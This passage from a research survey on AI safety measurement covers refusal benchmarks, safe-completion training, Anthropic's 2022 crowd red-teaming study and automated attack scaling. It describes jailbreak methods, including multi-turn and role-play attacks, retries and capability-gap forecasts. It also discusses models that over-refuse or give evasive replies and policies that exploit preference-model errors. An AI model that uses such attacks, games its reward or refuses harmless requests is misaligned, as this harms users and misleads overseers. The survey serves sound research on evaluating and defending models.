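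The index deliberately covers a narrow range of harms. Artificial Analysis consulted partners including NVIDIA and Microsoft, and started with harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. Its categories include offensive hacking, self-harm, child safety and weapons of mass destruction. The company left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right response is a matter of judgment, and data privacy because it depends heavily on context. This avoids most disputes about which requests a model should refuse, but it also leaves out many of the requests where helpfulness and harmlessness are hardest to reconcile.

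Artificial Analysis measures the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless requests that it answers. It then takes a weighted mean of the two, with more weight on refusals because the harms are so serious. The effect of such a weighting is easy to see with an ordinary average in which refusals count double:

score = (2 × harmful refused + harmless answered) / 3

Model A from the earlier example would score 85.3 and Model B 93.7. The model that refuses everything would score 66.7, while one that refuses 60% of harmful requests and answers 75% of harmless ones would score 65. Under a weighting like this, a useless model and a careless one could get similar middling scores, and readers would need the two separate rates to distinguish them.

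The company tests each model in the form a motivated attacker could access. It sends requests to closed models through the developer's own service, but runs open-weight models itself without safety classifiers, since anyone who downloads a model can leave them out. This is a fair comparison of what an attacker faces, but a poor way to compare how well developers trained their models, because a closed service may block a request before the model responds.

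For this reason, Artificial Analysis separates refusals by the service from refusals by the model. Suppose a provider's filter blocks 30 of 100 harmful requests and the model refuses 60 of the remaining 70. The product refuses 90%. Without the filter, the model might have refused all 30 of the blocked requests or none of them, so its own refusal rate could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. Only a test with the filter switched off could show how much of the product's score comes from training.

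### Training for safe answers instead of refusals

These benchmarks mostly treat a response as either compliance or refusal. Developers long trained models in the same way, to guess the user's intent and then either help fully or decline. When a request could come from a locksmith or a burglar, either option may be wrong.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes OpenAI's alternative, which judges the answer instead of the person asking and aims to make the model as helpful as it can be within the safety rules. The model first learns from examples that reason about OpenAI's written policies. Reinforcement learning then penalises unsafe answers in proportion to their severity and rewards helpfulness, whether the model does what the user asked or helps indirectly, for example by explaining the general idea without usable instructions or suggesting a safer way to reach the same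 goal.

Consider someone who asks how to open a lock without the key. Suppose a grader marks each reply from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety, and multiplies the two marks to get the reward. The marks here are invented:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| How such locks work, and how to prove residence to a locksmith | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

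The third reply scores highest, and the grader never has to decide whether the user is a burglar. A bare refusal scores low overall because it is unhelpful, whereas Anthropic's 2022 training rewarded such refusals enough that models learned to overuse them. The severity penalty is also larger for serious harms than for minor ones, while the 2022 training weighted all comparisons equally.

OpenAI compared safe-completion training with refusal training in controlled experiments. It also compared GPT-5, which used the new method, with its earlier model o3, which used the old one. Safe-completion models were safer on dual-use prompts, meaning requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and when they failed, their answers were less harmful. They were also substantially more helpful, and both human and automated graders consistently preferred them. By OpenAI's own measurements, then, the new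 training reduced both errors. The controlled experiments are the better evidence, since GPT-5 differed from o3 in much more than its safety training.

Unlike refusals, partial answers can sound responsible and still give away the dangerous part. In XSafeAI's *A Safety Report*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe "analytical operationalization", in which models respond to images with dangerous, usable details written as neutral academic analysis. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best on their benchmarks of combined images and text, with 92.14% of its responses safe, but scores fell as low as 44% on memes whose harmful meaning depends on cultural knowledge. A grader that misses such details during training would reward the model for including them.

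*ALTSTEER* (2026) tries to make refusals more useful. Its method steers the model towards explaining its refusal and offering constructive alternatives, without changing which requests it refuses. That may be all a user could reasonably expect for a request with no legitimate use, but the model would still refuse the locksmith's legitimate request, though more politely.

### Whether the trade-off has shrunk

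A developer can change a model's rates of harmful answers and wrong refusals in two ways. If the model gives each request a suspicion score and refuses everything above a cutoff, lowering the cutoff reduces harmful answers but increases wrong refusals, and raising it does the opposite. If the model gets better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, both errors can fall at once. Röttger and colleagues mostly saw the effect of moving the cutoff when they changed system prompts, whereas the larger preference models in Anthropic's 2022 experiments were better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

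Benchmarks suggest that the trade-off has shrunk for requests whose wording and context make their purpose clear. Models that once wrongly refused a question about balloons now saturate XSTest, which also penalises them for answering unsafe questions. Some of this improvement may come from training on the public test or on similar questions. To prevent this, Gray Swan, a company that specialises in red teaming, keeps the questions private in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests.

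The evidence is thinner for requests that could have a harmful or a harmless purpose. Safe-completion training seems to help with them because it gives the model more options than answering or refusing, but the measurements come from the developer. Harmful requests that look like ordinary work also remain difficult for many models. In Arena's test, the models complied with 18.9% of requests for help with scams and 11.6% for cyberattacks, perhaps because a scam message looks much like ordinary correspondence.

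### What a fixed set of questions misses

An attacker who gets a refusal can try again. When Arena counted the requests that a model carried out at least once in five runs, the average rose from 15% to 28.8%, even though nobody reworded anything between runs or argued with the model. For MiniMax's M3.1 Flash, the rate rose from 44.2% to 68.3%. It would have reached about 95% if every request had been equally likely to succeed.

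Arena also found that in 29.5% of cases, the model had already taken an action before it refused. A benchmark that scores only an agent's last message would count some of these cases as safe. The models complied in 26.9% of runs when they began by using a tool, but in only 2.1% when they began by replying in words.

Longer conversations can change the ranking of models. *Proprietary Problems*, from Cisco, which sells AI security products, compares single-message attacks with multi-turn ones. With multi-turn attacks, the success rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and from 18.10% to 73.35% against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, but fell by almost 35 percentage points against Amazon's Nova Lite. The rate changed by more than 15 points for eight of the 15 models, so a single-message score is a poor guide to how a model will hold up in a longer exchange. Settings matter too. Switching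 on step-by-step reasoning in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks by nearly 45 points.

An average over many kinds of attack can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose a benchmark tries ten techniques equally often, and one succeeds 80% of the time while the other nine always fail. The average success rate is 8%, but an attacker who discovers the working technique will succeed 80% of the time. Gray Swan's newest results show low success rates even for deliberate jailbreaks. Attacks seeking help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These figures are for a single attempt, however.

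Fixed questions measure over-refusal better than they measure harmful compliance, because people with innocent questions rarely search for a model's weak points. If the harmless questions resemble what people really ask, the share refused is a fair estimate of how often the model will refuse such people. The share of harmful requests answered is closer to a minimum, because a determined attacker will try wordings that the benchmark did not include. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI's testers, who searched in this way, reliably broke Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards for under $300.

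## Anthropic's 2022 human red-teaming study across model sizes

Anthropic's 2022 study had people attack the models instead of using a fixed set of questions, so an attacker could read a refusal and try something else. Between November 2021 and June 2022, 324 crowdworkers in the United States made 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes. Ganguli and colleagues published the results and transcripts in August 2022. They knew of no other public collection of attacks on a model trained with RLHF to be safe.

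### How workers attacked the models

The researchers asked workers to chat with an AI assistant and "get it to say obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". Workers chose their own topics, kept to one per conversation and briefly described their plan before they began. The researchers suggested a few topics but did not define harm. At each turn, the worker picked the more harmful of two replies, as in the training experiments. Most conversations lasted one to four turns. At the end, workers rated their own success from 0 ("not successful") to 4 ("very successful").

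Offering two replies at each turn gives the attacker twice as many chances to get a harmful one. If 5% of a model's replies are harmful, a worker who gets two replies at each of four turns will see at least one harmful reply in about 34% of conversations. Success rates from this study therefore describe whole conversations with a persistent person, not the share of replies that were harmful.

The software assigned workers to models at random and did not tell them which model they had. All the models came from the same family of pretrained networks, with 2.7, 13 or 52 billion parameters. This table gives the number of attacks on each:

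| Model type | 2.7 billion | 13 billion | 52 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1,151 | 2,587 | 1,414 |
| Prompted | 2,044 | 2,174 | 17,739 |
| Rejection sampling | 1,445 | 1,263 | 1,273 |
| RLHF | 2,498 | 2,292 | 3,081 |

The plain model, which served as the control, was given one example conversation, just enough to make it reply like an assistant. The prompted model was given 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, or was trained to reproduce their effect. For rejection sampling, the prompted model generated 16 replies, and a preference model selected the two least harmful to show the worker. The RLHF models were trained to be helpful and harmless. In both rejection sampling and RLHF, the preference model was the same size as the model that generated the replies.

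The largest prompted model received almost half of all the attacks because Ganguli and colleagues used the workers' choices in those conversations to train the preference models. The rejection-sampling and RLHF models needed that data, so the random assignment can only have covered the models available at the time. Some workers may have had months of practice before these later models were ready, which would make the models look weaker than they were.

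### One measure improved with size and the other did not

The main measure was the minimum harmlessness score. A preference model scored each of the assistant's replies given the conversation so far, and the lowest score became the score for the whole conversation. By this measure, the RLHF models became harder to attack with each increase in size, while the other three types showed no trend. The 52-billion-parameter RLHF model scored about the same as the rejection-sampling model of that size. Since rejection sampling had done well even on the smallest model, the RLHF trend amounts to catching up with a method that already worked at every size.

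The minimum score in a conversation tends to fall as the conversation gets longer, because each new reply is another chance for a low score. A model that made attackers give up early would therefore look safer than it was. That probably doesn't explain the trend, since Ganguli and colleagues got much the same results when they averaged the scores in each conversation.

The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size for any type of model. Like the scores, they showed that models with rejection sampling were the hardest to attack and that the prompted model was no harder to attack than the plain one. The second result surprised the researchers, because the 14 examples in the prompt had made models less toxic in an earlier test with fixed prompts. They suggest that the fixed prompts were less adversarial than the workers' live attacks.

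One way to reconcile the two measures is that the ratings could be too noisy to show a real improvement. Each RLHF model received over 2,000 attacks, so chance alone should not hide a difference of more than about three percentage points, provided the attacks were independent. Mistakes in judging success are a bigger problem. If workers recognise 80% of real successes and wrongly count 15% of failures as successes, a fall in the true success rate from 40% to 30% will appear as a fall from 41% to 34.5%. Such errors could hide a modest trend but would not easily hide a large one.

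The measures also capture different things. A larger RLHF model might give harmful replies as often as a smaller one but make them milder, which would raise the average score without changing the success rate. Workers may also have lowered their standards, counting small slips as successes after struggling with a model that was hard to break. The researchers asked workers how harmful and how actionable the replies were, which might have helped distinguish these explanations, but they saw no clear signal in the answers and did not report them.

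Some conversations still went badly with both RLHF and rejection sampling, giving the distribution of scores a long lower tail that the average doesn't show. In one published example, an RLHF model kept helping with a harmful request, making up some of the information, before it refused.

### Why rejection sampling was so hard to beat

Suppose each of the 16 candidate replies has the same independent chance of being harmful, and the preference model ranks them perfectly. The worker sees the two top-ranked replies, so a harmful one appears only if at least 15 of the 16 are harmful. If half of the model's replies to a request are harmful, that happens about once in 4,000 turns, whereas a worker who saw two unfiltered replies would find a harmful one 75% of the time. If 90% are harmful, the worker sees a harmful reply on about 51% of turns. Rejection sampling should therefore stop nearly all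 occasional failures but help much less with requests that the underlying model almost always answers badly.

Ganguli and colleagues thought the rejection-sampling models were harmless largely because they were evasive. Among 16 replies there is often one that dodges the question, and the filter will choose it if the preference model scores it well. Preference models make mistakes, and these ones probably scored evasive replies too highly, since the workers' comparisons had favoured such replies.

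An evasive reply counts as a failed attack even when the request was harmless. In the red-teaming half of Anthropic's training data, Chehbouni and colleagues found a cluster of questions that no model could answer harmfully, such as whether time flows only forward.

### The score was also the training target

The minimum harmlessness score comes from the same preference model, or set of models, used to train the assistant with RLHF. A better score could mean that the assistant had become less harmful, or that it had learned to produce responses that the preference model scores highly. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they expected the RLHF models to do well on this measure because they had trained them to maximise harmlessness.

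Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out how much of a better score is real in a simple case. Treat each score as the sum of true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed:

expected true gain = gain in score × V / (V + E)

V is the variance of true quality and E is the variance of the error. If E equals V for the poorer preference model, half of any gain in score is real, so a two-point gain would mean a one-point improvement in true quality. If E is a third of V for the better model, three quarters of the gain is real, so the same two-point gain would mean an improvement of 1.5 points.

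True quality always rises along with the score in this simple case, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it eventually fell. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices, and then trained policies to please the smaller ones. The stand-in's score for a policy first rose and then declined, following this curve:

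true score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The constant α determines the early gains and β the later losses, and the true score peaks where log d = α/β − 1. In these experiments, α barely depended on the size of the reward model, while β changed smoothly with it. Policies trained against larger reward models reached higher true scores and could train for longer before the true score began to fall.

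The size of the policy mattered much less. Gao and colleagues trained policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger policy started better and gained less from training, but the gap between its reward-model score and its true score was almost the same as the smaller policy's. Anthropic enlarged the policy and the preference model together, so we can't tell from its results which of the two caused the trend. A small assistant trained against a large preference model might have done just as well.

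It also matters which preference model scored the conversations. Ganguli and colleagues trained one at each size but call the scorer only "our harmlessness preference model". If the largest scored every conversation, then the largest RLHF model was scored by the same preference model used to train it, while the smaller ones were scored by a model that did not share all the errors they had learned to exploit. Scores could then rise with model size even without any real improvement. If each preference model scored the assistants of its own size, every RLHF model had this advantage, but the scores came from three different models and may not share a common scale.

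A further overlap affects the largest prompted model. The preference models were trained on workers' choices between pairs of its replies during attacks, and its transcripts include only the reply from each pair that workers marked as more harmful. The preference model used for scoring had therefore already been trained to give many of these replies low scores. This may help explain why, only at 52 billion parameters, the plain model appeared less harmful than the prompted one, a result the researchers call counter-intuitive. It may also have widened the apparent gap between the prompted and RLHF models of that size.

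### Reasons to think the trend is partly real

The rejection sampling results are some evidence against a purely circular explanation. Rejection sampling also used preference models that grew with the assistant, yet its scores stayed flat, so a larger preference model does not automatically produce a higher score. This evidence is limited because rejection sampling can only choose among replies the prompted model would have written anyway. Reinforcement learning can move a model towards replies it would almost never have produced, which gives it more room to exploit the scorer's errors.

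A separate score gives better evidence that RLHF reduced harm. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues used a language model to predict workers' 0-to-4 success ratings, and no assistant had been trained to maximize this automated score. By this score, the HH model became less harmful during training, while the helpful-only model became more harmful. The researchers warn that workers may have used the 0-to-4 scale differently. In addition, no attacker adapted the prompts, and the test covered only 52-billion-parameter models, so it doesn't show whether RLHF worked better on larger models.

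Even if the trend is real, size may not be the direct cause. Bai and colleagues collected nearly all of their comparisons from 52-billion-parameter models, so smaller models wrote replies unlike those the preference models had learned to judge. Small models were also harder to train stably, and the researchers cut some runs short. The weaker results at 2.7 billion parameters could reflect training data that suited the largest model. Researchers could test this by collecting new comparisons from models of each size.

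The amount of data also limits what RLHF can achieve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper bound on the true improvement in a simplified setting:

true gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the allowed KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons. σ measures how much the quality of replies varies, and p is the chance that any given reply is a candidate answer to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise the bound. More data raises it slowly; with p set to 1, going from 42,000 comparisons to 420,000 raises it by about 10%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model used in place of human judges, a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results.

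The proof treats the quality of each reply as independent, so it ignores what a large network has learned about harm before it is trained on any comparisons. That earlier learning is a plausible reason for larger models to learn more from the same 42,000 comparisons. But the preference model's score, unlike the true gain, has no ceiling. It can keep rising after the true gain has stopped, so it is a poor measure of whether larger models did learn more.

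### What an independent measure would have to show

An independent test would need judges who played no part in training the assistants and did not know which model wrote each reply. To confirm the main result, they would have to find that harmful replies became rarer or milder as the RLHF models grew, while those from the other three model types did not change with size.

The judges would also have to be equally reliable at every size. Larger models may be better at writing harmful replies that do not look harmful, and a judge that misses more of them will report a false improvement. In this invented example, the true rate never changes:

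| Model size | True harmful share | Harmful replies caught | Harmless replies wrongly flagged | Measured harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 30% | 90% | 10% | 34% |
| 13 billion | 30% | 80% | 10% | 31% |
| 52 billion | 30% | 70% | 10% | 28% |

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers write down exactly what counts as success and report the judge's errors for each model. For this study, the judges should also record evasive replies separately from thoughtful refusals. To find the cause of the trend, the researchers would need to vary the sizes of the assistant and the preference model independently.

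Anthropic had three reviewers read 500 attacks on the largest prompted model and 500 on the largest RLHF model, and rate how successful each was. Nobody rated attacks on the smaller RLHF models this way, but the transcripts are public, so outsiders still could. With 500 conversations from each model size, they could detect a difference of about six percentage points in the success rate. The harmlessness scorer is not public, so outsiders can't check how it judged particular replies.

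### How far the ratings can be trusted

Workers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful, though the figure depends on which ratings count as success. Most ratings were at the two ends of the scale, with more at 0 than at 4. In the released data, 8,934 attacks (23%) have the top rating.

Reviewers often disagreed with the attackers and with one another. Ganguli and colleagues measured this with Fleiss's kappa, which compares the agreement among raters with what chance would produce:

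kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.32 among the original attacker and the three reviewers on the five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes (3 or 4) or no. Leaving out the attacker raised it to 0.55, so part of the disagreement was between the attackers and the reviewers.

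Some of the improvement occurs because the statistic counts a disagreement between 3 and 4 the same as one between 0 and 4. If 35% of attacks count as successes, two people guessing at that rate would agree about 55% of the time, and the yes-or-no kappa of 0.49 means that the raters agreed about 77% of the time. That level of agreement shows that the ratings are meaningful, but it is too low to rely on one person's rating of one conversation.

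The attacks also came mostly from a small group, with about 50 workers producing roughly 80% of them. Most workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, which rewarded speed. Some reused templates, such as asking for an insult about one group after another with a different first letter each time. Thousands of near-copies like these provide much less information than the same number of distinct attacks would.

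Statisticians estimate this loss by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of attacks per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's results. Fifty workers who made 80% of the attacks would average about 620 each. With a correlation of only 0.05, their 31,000 attacks would give an estimate of the overall success rate about as precise as one from 1,000 independent attacks. Comparisons between models lose less precision, because the same worker often attacked several models and any consistent skill or habit of that worker affected the results for all of them.

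Ganguli and colleagues checked whether prolific or unusually skilled attackers had produced the main results. They fitted a statistical model to estimate the effects of model size, model type and their interaction. It gave each worker a personal baseline and controlled for the harmfulness of the planned attack and the platform that had supplied the worker. The main results held for both the harmlessness scores and the self-ratings, so it is unlikely that they arose because a few talented attackers happened to be assigned the weaker models. The analysis does not correct for practice over the months of the study, or for a worker whose favourite trick worked on only one type of model. It also does not remove the circularity, because the harmlessness scores came from the same scorer.

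### Success by type of harm

The reviewers also labelled the 1,000 attacks by subject. The most common labels were discrimination, hate speech, incitement to violence, bullying and non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying or cheating. Of these, attacks seeking non-violent unethical behaviour succeeded relatively often, perhaps because the harm is subtler. Judging by a map of the whole dataset, workers seem to have had more success with requests for advice on violence than with attempts to draw out offensive language.

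Harandizadeh, Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *Risk and Response in Large Language Models*, sorted the released attacks with topic-modelling software and matched the topics to broader kinds of risk. They dropped two categories that did not match the human labels well, which left about 24,000 attacks. Success here means a self-rating of 4:

| Type of harm | Attacks | Successes | Success rate | Share of attacks made on prompted models |
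|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious uses | 12,397 | 3,498 | 28% | 54% |
| Discrimination and hate | 9,907 | 2,128 | 21% | 55% |
| Information hazards | 1,713 | 309 | 18% | 79% |

Information hazards are leaks of private or dangerous information. Attacks of this type had the lowest success rate, even though most targeted prompted models, which had little protection. The models may have lacked the information. Ganguli and colleagues found 916 attacks that sought personal details, and they checked some of the addresses the models gave, which appeared to be made up.

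Even among successful attacks, Harandizadeh and colleagues found that the harmlessness scorer rated information hazards as less harmful than the other two kinds of harm, though with only 309 cases the estimate is uncertain. They got the same ordering when they trained a second model to imitate the scores and applied it to new prompts, but this is weak confirmation because the second model would have reproduced any bias in the first. If the ordering is right, giving away a real home address could lower a model's score less than repeating an insult, so its average score depends partly on what its attackers happened to ask about.

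### What the crowd missed

Anthropic's staff also attacked the models informally and found successful methods that do not appear in the released data. One was role-play, in which the attacker asks the assistant to act as a malevolent character. The RLHF model then produced offensive text that it would otherwise have avoided. The attack works because playing a role on request is normal for a helpful assistant, so the model's training to be helpful conflicts with its training to be harmless.

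Crowdworkers made 7,871 attacks on RLHF models, but the measured success rate does not reflect this weakness. A success rate depends on which methods attackers know, so it can rise suddenly when a new method spreads, even if the model hasn't changed.

The workers also never asked for malicious software, so the study didn't test this, even though the models had learned from some Python code. Some workers asked for help with explosives and illegal drugs, but the researchers were unsure whether they knew enough chemistry to tell a dangerous answer from a plausible invention. A worker who mistakes nonsense or incomplete instructions for working ones may record the attack as a success. Ganguli and colleagues proposed bringing in specialist organisations for such subjects.

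### How much three sizes can establish

Three model sizes are too few to establish a trend with much confidence. If size had no effect and the order were random, one type of model would still improve at both increases in size one time in six, and at least one of four independent types would do so about half the time. With thousands of attacks, sampling noise alone is an unlikely explanation for the RLHF result, but an accident in training one of the three RLHF models would affect every conversation with it. More attacks on the same models would measure that effect more precisely without showing whether size caused it.

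The largest model had about 19 times as many parameters as the smallest. Within that range, the preference model's scores for RLHF models trained with this recipe improved with size under attack from ordinary people. The study doesn't show whether the trend would continue in larger models or hold against more skilled attackers. Workers earned less than $2 for each attempt, which lasted a few turns. Two thirds of those who answered a survey had a college degree, but the researchers had not selected workers for any skill in breaking software.

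The study gives stronger evidence that RLHF models can fail than that larger ones fail less often. A transcript in which an RLHF model gives harmful help shows that the training left a gap, even if the scorer and the raters misjudged many other conversations. Testing whether larger models have fewer gaps would take more models and stronger attacks. *HarmBench* (2024), a later comparison using automated attacks, found that success rates varied little with size within a model family but a great deal between families.

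## Automated attacks with model size and capability varied

Human attackers get tired, learn new tricks and choose their own topics, so no two models in Anthropic's 2022 study faced quite the same attacks. A program can send the same requests to dozens of models thousands of times. Researchers can also increase the effort put into the attack in measured steps, which shows how well a model would resist an attacker who puts in ten or a hundred times as much.

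Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind introduced this approach in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), six months before Anthropic published its results. One language model wrote questions, the chatbot under test answered them, and a classifier flagged offensive replies. The chatbot was a pretrained model with 280 billion parameters and a written prompt, but had no RLHF training. It gave offensive replies to 18,444 of half a million questions, or 3.7%.

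The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the question-writing model to provoke offensive replies, and its success rate rose above 40%. However, 78% of its questions now contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible worked so well. The higher rate therefore mostly reflects a single weakness. The method also misses any harm the classifier can't recognise, however many questions the model generates. Perez and colleagues recommended using it alongside human testers.

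### Size without safety training

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) compared models across a far wider range of sizes than Anthropic had. The Pythia models, all trained on the same public text dataset, ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Alibaba's newer Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 14 billion.

Most of the tests used classifiers. The researchers replaced the part of each network that produces text with one that chooses between two labels, then trained the network on 20,000 examples of a task such as telling spam from ordinary email. In two of the tasks, which used Anthropic's human comparisons, the classifier read two conversations and picked the one in which the assistant was more helpful, or more harmless.

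An attack program then searched for a short string of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads) that would make the classifier change its answer when added to the input. The test counted only examples that the classifier had got right before the attack, so a model could not look fragile just because it was bad at the task.

Larger models were often harder to fool, but not reliably. In telling positive film reviews from negative ones, the attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. In spam detection, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one about a fiftieth of the size. When the task was to say which of two words was longer, size gave no protection. The results for Qwen2.5 were similarly mixed. Since these classifiers had no safety training, the experiment shows roughly how much protection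 size provides by itself, and a developer could not rely on that protection.

The attacker's effort had a much steadier effect. Howe and colleagues fitted curves of this form:

p / (1 − p) = B × C^a

Here p is the success rate, C is the computing power used in the attack, and B and a depend on the model and the task. If a is 0.5, for example, using a hundred times as much computing power multiplies the odds of success by ten, which raises a success rate of 1% to about 9%. The success rate rose smoothly in this way across model sizes and attack methods. Larger models usually take more computing power to attack, partly because the attacker has to run the target model on every attempt.

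### Which side gains from spending more

The researchers then tried to harden the classifiers through adversarial training, which means attacking a model and training it to answer the altered inputs correctly. Each round added 200 new attacked examples to a pool, and the model trained on a mix of attacked and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought the rate below 5% for models of every size.

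Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computing power overall because each example took more to find and train on. This supports one possible explanation for the 2022 trend, that Anthropic's larger models learned more from the same red-teaming comparisons. But models of all sizes improved at similar rates from their different starting points, so the training did not widen the larger classifiers' lead.

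To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues measured how much an attacker had to spend to succeed 2% of the time after different amounts of adversarial training. The relationship was roughly:

attack cost = constant × (training cost)^s

The exponent s was below 1 for every model size the researchers studied. If it were 0.5, doubling the training compute would raise the compute needed for an attack by only 41%, so an attacker who also doubled their compute would gain an advantage. For a model of fixed size, that advantage grows as both sides use more compute. Larger models started from a better position, and the researchers suggest that defenders could eventually win if they keep increasing both model size and training. However, this extrapolates far beyond the models they tested, which had at most 12 billion parameters.

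The comparison also leaves out how often each side has to repeat its work. Adversarial training protects a model against every later input, whereas these attackers had to run a new search for each one. A universal jailbreak would remove much of that disadvantage, because one search would work for many requests.

Training against one attack helped less against others. When the attacker put the added string 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, larger models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones lost more. When the string came at the start, no model reliably kept its robustness.

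### How far classifiers can stand in for chat models

A classifier has one correct label for each input, and an attack succeeds if the classifier outputs a different one. A chat model can fail in more ways, because it has to recognise a harmful request in any form and may have to keep declining over a long conversation. A successful attack on a chat model also has to produce usable help, which a very small model may be unable to give. The classifiers also learned from correct labels, whereas RLHF rewards a model according to a preference model's imperfect scores.

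The classifiers are a closer match for preference models, which also judge text that someone else has written. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested three preference models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, all trained on 26 million comparisons. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the hardest to fool, and attacks that inserted sentences worked better on larger models. But in Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments, larger preference models held up better when a policy trained against them. A larger preference model can therefore be more robust to a policy training against it without being more robust to inserted sentences.

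Howe and colleagues also ran one test on chat models, using versions of Qwen2.5 that had received safety training. Each increase in size lowered the attack's success rate. The researchers think the larger models had learned more from their safety training, as in the classifier experiments. The test may understate the difference between sizes, because it counted only the requests that each model refused before any attack. The smallest model refused 56% of the harmful requests and the largest refused 98%, so the smallest was probably tested on an easier set, made up of the requests it was most inclined to refuse.

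### The gap between attacker and target

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, varied the attacker as well as the target. They tested more than 600 pairs of language models, with one model in each pair trying to persuade the other to give harmful help. In most of the methods, the attacker read the target's replies and adjusted its approach, as a person would. They first trained the attackers not to refuse, so that unwillingness to attack would not be mistaken for a lack of ability.

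The researchers tested each pair on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts at each. The success rate is the share of requests that the target answered at least once, with the method that worked best for that pair. They measured capability with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

They converted both capability and success into log-odds:

logit(x) = log(x / (1 − x))

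This stretches the scale near its ends, so that an improvement from 90% to 99% counts for much more than one from 50% to 59%. The capability gap and the predicted success rate are then:

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

logit(success rate) = k × gap + b

The value of b determines how often an attacker succeeds against an equally capable target, and k determines how quickly that rate changes as the capability gap widens. The median values across most targets were k = 1.73 and b = −0.79, so the formula predicts that a target will answer about 31% of requests from an equally capable attacker.

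Panfilov and colleagues used these values to forecast how a human attacker would fare, assuming that the person's capability corresponds to a score of 89.8%. The formula gives:

| Target's score | Gap | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.77 | 91% |
| 80% | 0.79 | 64% |
| 90% | −0.02 | 30% |
| 95% | −0.77 | 11% |
| 99% | −2.42 | 0.7% |

These rates form an S-shaped curve when plotted against the capability gap. Success stays high while the target is much less capable than the attacker, drops quickly as the target matches and then exceeds the attacker, and levels off near zero. The curve fitted to Qwen2.5 models also came close to the results for leading closed models from OpenAI and Google, which the researchers had excluded from the fit.

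The forecast assumes that attack methods stay much the same, but people learn from successful attacks and share what they learn. Panfilov and colleagues found that stronger methods shifted the whole curve, so attackers could succeed against targets further ahead of them in capability. Another limitation is that MMLU-Pro doesn't measure skill at attacking. Attackers' average success correlated more strongly with their scores in subjects such as psychology than with their scores in science and engineering, which suggests that persuasion matters but doesn't prove it.

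### Could the gap explain the 2022 trend?

Anthropic's study assigned people to models at random, so the attackers facing the largest model were on average no more capable than those facing the smallest. The attackers' advantage in capability over the model therefore shrank as the models grew. That alone could make larger RLHF models harder to attack, as Ganguli and colleagues found, even if the training worked no better at larger sizes.

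The attackers' advantage also shrank for the plain and prompted models, yet those did not become harder to attack, which is a problem for this explanation. Capability probably protects a model only when its training has taught it to refuse.

The other difficulty is that the median curve is almost flat for targets as weak as the 2022 models. MMLU-Pro did not exist then, but suppose the smallest model would have scored 12%, barely better than guessing, and the largest 20%. For a human attacker with a score of 89.8%, the formula predicts attack success rates of 99.8% and 99.5%. A trend could be visible if the RLHF models were unusually resistant for their capability, as Meta's Llama 2 models were. Panfilov and colleagues left the Llama 2 models out of the median because they fitted the curve poorly. With the values for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 (k = 1.0 and b = −3.7), the predicted rates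 are 61% and 47%. Attackers weaker than the forecast assumes could also produce a trend, and Anthropic's workers mostly gave up within four turns.

### When the attacker's model is equally strong

Attackers can now use a language model instead of relying on their own abilities. If their models remain as capable as the targets, the capability gap stays at zero and the median formula predicts a success rate of 31%, however capable both become. Releasing a stronger open-weight model would also make existing products easier to attack, even if those products didn't change.

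The fits for individual targets suggest that larger models could do even worse under these conditions. The researchers estimated k by changing the attacker while the target stayed the same, so any effect of the target's own size shows up mainly in b. In the Qwen2.5 family, b was 1.31 for the smallest model and 2.83 for the largest. The fitted values for those two models predict these success rates:

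| Attacker | Against 0.5 billion parameters | Against 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (scores 21%) | 84% | 27% |
| Strong (scores 62%) | 97% | 94% |
| Equal to the target | 79% | 94% |

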